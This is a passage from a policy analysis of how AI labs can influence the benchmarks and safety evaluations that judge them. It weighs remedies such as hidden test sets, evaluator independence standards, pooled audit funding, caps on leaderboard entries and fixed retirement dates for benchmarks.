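Keeping test questions secret also means that outsiders have to trust whoever holds them instead of the developers. Scale AI keeps private test sets for its SEAL leaderboards, and it also sells training data to AI companies. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the test tasks and training tasks could follow similar patterns, which would help Scale's clients even if nobody leaked a question. A government laboratory has fewer commercial ties, but outsiders still have to take its word that the questions are good.

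Safeguards have often not worked well. Anyone could inspect the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and a LessWrong post described its faults more than four months before OpenAI published its own audit. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, and Epoch corrected or removed 42% of them after the benchmark had been in use for about 19 months.

Benchmarks also differ from the SAT because a student forgets most of the questions, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every one. Benchmark makers therefore need a supply of new questions, which lasts longer if they test models in rounds. If six labs each release a model every quarter and every model gets 100 new questions, the maker needs 2,400 a year. If all six models take the same 100 questions on the same day each quarter, the maker needs only 400. Labs would probably dislike this because they would have to wait for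 the next round instead of announcing a score at launch.

### Keeping donors and interested parties out of the design

ARC Prize keeps donors away from its scoring and hidden test data, but it offers some of them a role advising on what the next benchmark should measure. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes stricter separation for organisations that run tests. Companies would have no seats on the board, and the organisation would have to be able to survive the loss of any one funder. ARC Prize would have trouble meeting the funding condition if the reported donations are right, because Ndea gave about 64% of the money it received from labs.

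Barring donors from advising on a benchmark means losing useful advice. A donor's engineers may know exactly where current models fail, and a small non-profit may not be able to find that out alone. One compromise would be to let donors comment publicly on a draft, on the same terms as everyone else.

Another way to separate the roles is to have one organisation design a test and another run it. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the US government would create benchmarks and outside firms would do the testing. This takes the design away from companies that do business with the labs, though Scale, which would run the tests, is one of those companies.

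Medicine has a more developed rule for conflicts of interest on committees. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under review also count.

This rule would be difficult to copy in MLPerf, where nearly everyone who votes on disputed results has entered the round. If everyone with an interest had to stand aside, hardly anyone would be left to vote. A limit on related votes might be more practical. MLPerf already counts a company and its subsidiaries as one voter, and it could extend the idea to a chip maker and its customers. For example, if eight of 24 voters sell systems with the same company's chips and vote together, they need five of the other 16 voters for a majority. Capping the group at four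 votes would reduce the total to 20, and they would then need seven. The change would be modest, and it would be unfair to any customers who were voting independently. It also would not affect choices that a task force makes before the vote.

### Outside audits, and who counts as independent

The longest-running outside audit in computer benchmarking is the TPC's, which requires a certified auditor to approve a database result before a company publishes it. The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator who tests a company's models or works inside the company for a time.

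The main standard for such evaluators comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page explains that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs it. The Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Its rules on conflicts of interest include three main elements:

- The company that made the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
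- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including any stake that a competitor of the company owns in the evaluator.
- A checklist asks whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. Under these conditions, evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should control what they publish, apart from temporary cuts to protect secrets, privacy or safety. They should also have as much access as the company's senior risk staff.

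Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist covers only current jobs, while the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic before its stock-market listing was discussing a job there, yet the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The evaluator, METR, seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose arguably covers job offers too, but evaluators would be less likely to overlook a specific question about them.

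An investment from a developer's competitor can also give an assessor a reason to be too hard on that developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue as an assessor.

The Forum's members also have close ties to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that several of them share funders and personnel, and that the head of one, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations captured. The examples show that evaluators had reasons to be lenient, but none shows that anyone softened a finding.

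Evaluators' fear of losing future access is harder to address with a rule. A company can decline to invite back an evaluator who publishes a harsh report, without explaining why. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, both of which would require contracts or laws.

These rules cover people who assess a company's systems, not people who design benchmarks. If the letter's ban on other significant business also covered benchmark makers, it would probably have ruled out Epoch's original contract with OpenAI. It might also rule out Arena, depending on how much of its revenue comes from the labs it ranks.

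### What governments ask for, and whether evaluators need a licence

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmarks, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST doesn't mention conflicts of interest in its announcement. It invited public comments until the end of March but said it didn't plan to publish them, so readers can't easily check whether a leading developer asked for a change and got it.

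A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). If many buyers built their own evaluations, fewer would rely on public benchmarks, so a slanted one would do less damage. Large buyers could probably afford this, but small businesses would still have to use the public scores.

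Other governments have concentrated on openness and access. The international network of government AI institutes finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and repeat it where feasible. That would help expose a biased method, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal who paid for the evaluation.

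In Europe, the AI Act's Code of Practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report of an AI Office workshop on what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator.

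The United States has no agreed definition. The White House announced an accord with large AI companies on 29 September 2026 that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't say who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator therefore needs no licence, and two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. (Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules would be good for business.)

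*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that New York's law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developers' discretion. By contrast, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California wants mandatory audits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which would let companies keep much of their discretion.

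The most detailed alternative is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Assigning auditors matters more for independence than accrediting them, because a company couldn't choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

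A company that expects a bad report could still stay out, since the fees are optional. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a president might be able to pressure it to protect a favoured company.

Licensing could also reduce competition among evaluators, because established audit firms could meet the requirements more easily than a university group, and experienced evaluators are already scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution has yet evaluated leading models at scale. A licence can confirm that an evaluator is competent, but the result still depends on the developer's choices if the developer designed the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting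 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

### Paying for tests from a common fund

A company that can't choose its evaluator may still influence one that depends on its money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing Enron, an energy company that also paid it millions in consulting fees. The paper proposes that AI companies pay 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose the assessors, pay them, and rotate them between companies.

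At 2025 levels of spending, they estimate that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. Even $10 million would pay, at list prices, for nearly 28 repeats of the 12 runs that ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. It would also cover most of the fundraising target of AVERI, a new institute promoting AI audits, which is trying to raise $13 million for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

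Pooling reduces the income an evaluator would lose by offending a company. If six companies contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator with a single sponsor would lose all of it. But this works only when the companies want different things. All six might prefer an easy safety test and could then pressure the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, could provide the initial funding, so this risk would exist from the start.

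MLCommons already pools its members' dues, but the companies that pay also vote on the tests, so it provides little evidence of how well a fund would work if it kept the companies out of design decisions. The AI Safety Fund is closer to that arrangement because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it, but the fund hasn't been used to choose auditors on the scale that Koivula and Tlaie have in mind.

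Public money avoids dependence on the companies but can disappear. CASP lost its government grant in 2025 and turned to Google DeepMind. AVERI has raised $7.5 million from private donors, including employees of leading AI companies. Those employees may want more accountability, but they may also own shares in their employers.

None of these funds gives an evaluator a copy of an unreleased model. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has noted that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access. Only the developers can loosen those limits, either by choice or because a law requires it.

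### Equal limits on private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested a limit of three private variants on Chatbot Arena. This would remove most, but not all, of the inflation that comes from publishing only the best score. With 3,000 votes per variant, the average inflation would be about 5 points, compared with 13 for a developer that enters 27 variants.

The paper also recommended publishing every score, which would let readers allow for luck. But this would reveal unreleased products, so labs might enter fewer of them, and Arena's visitors would then see fewer new models. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its "preliminary" label for privately tested models deals with the score inflation, but large labs can still collect more data.

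Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, uses a related method. As Truong and colleagues describe it, entrants get feedback on one set of data while they work, but a hidden set decides the final ranking, so luck on the first set doesn't carry over. The benchmark maker needs two sets of questions, and the method fails if entrants can learn their hidden scores and then try again.

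A leaderboard's limit on entries is also easy to avoid, because a lab with hundreds of millions of users can compare variants on its own service.

### Retiring tests on a date set in advance

If a benchmark's makers set a review date at the start, nobody can suspect a company of timing the review because a rival has taken the lead. A yearly review of SWE-bench Verified would have fallen in August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, and reviewers might have found the broken problems six months earlier.

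CASP comes closest to this in practice because it uses new molecules for every contest. Its organisers still decide which categories to keep, but no competitor can prolong the use of a set of questions it does well on.

Replacing benchmarks regularly is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Benchmark makers can make comparison easier by running the same models on the old and new versions, as Cognition did with FrontierCode. Frequent redesign also gives the leading companies more chances to influence the new version, so a retirement date helps most when people outside those companies write the replacement.

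In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, new benchmarks reduced concentration far more than penalties for reusing over-fitted ones did. This is a reason to fund new tests before trying to discourage people from using old ones, but a weak one, because new benchmarks cost nothing in the simulation. The simulation also never retires a benchmark, so we can't use it to judge whether fixed retirement dates would help. Evidence that fields with more new benchmarks became less concentrated would make the result more convincing.

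### Which channels remain open

In the table, "tested" means that someone has used the safeguard on a real benchmark or evaluation, even if nobody has measured its effect.

| Channel of influence | Tested in practice | Only proposed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and retiring tests | New questions for every CASP round | Retirement dates set at launch for AI benchmarks | Labs choose what their own tests measure and which scores they report |
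| Committee votes | One vote per company, and the TPC's outside auditors | A cap on votes from one supplier's customers | Choices that task forces make before the vote |
| Money | Epoch's disclosures, ARC Prize's recusal rule and academic panel, and public grants | A common fund that chooses the assessors, and a ban on donors advising on design | Hope of another grant or contract |
| Access to questions | Hidden data in NIST's face recognition tests and Kaggle's competitions | Private content with public design as the norm for AI benchmarks | Questions that pass through developers' servers, and the holder's own conflicts |
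| Private testing | Arena's preliminary scores | Equal limits, with every score published | Extra data for labs that enter many models |
| Models that build or grade tests | Mixed panels of judges, and checks against human graders | Scoring old and new models on the questions that a filter discarded | A small disadvantage for labs outside the panel |
| Compute and early access | ARC Prize's promise to disclose free credits | Protection from retaliation, and a public or pooled budget for testing | Fear of losing access to the next model |
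| Test set-up | ARC Prize's separate scores for each harness | Outside organisations running every test that labs quote at launch | Tools that a developer hides behind its API |
| Safety evaluations | The AEF-1 checklist | Accredited auditors whom a neutral body assigns | Companies set their own thresholds and usually choose their evaluators |
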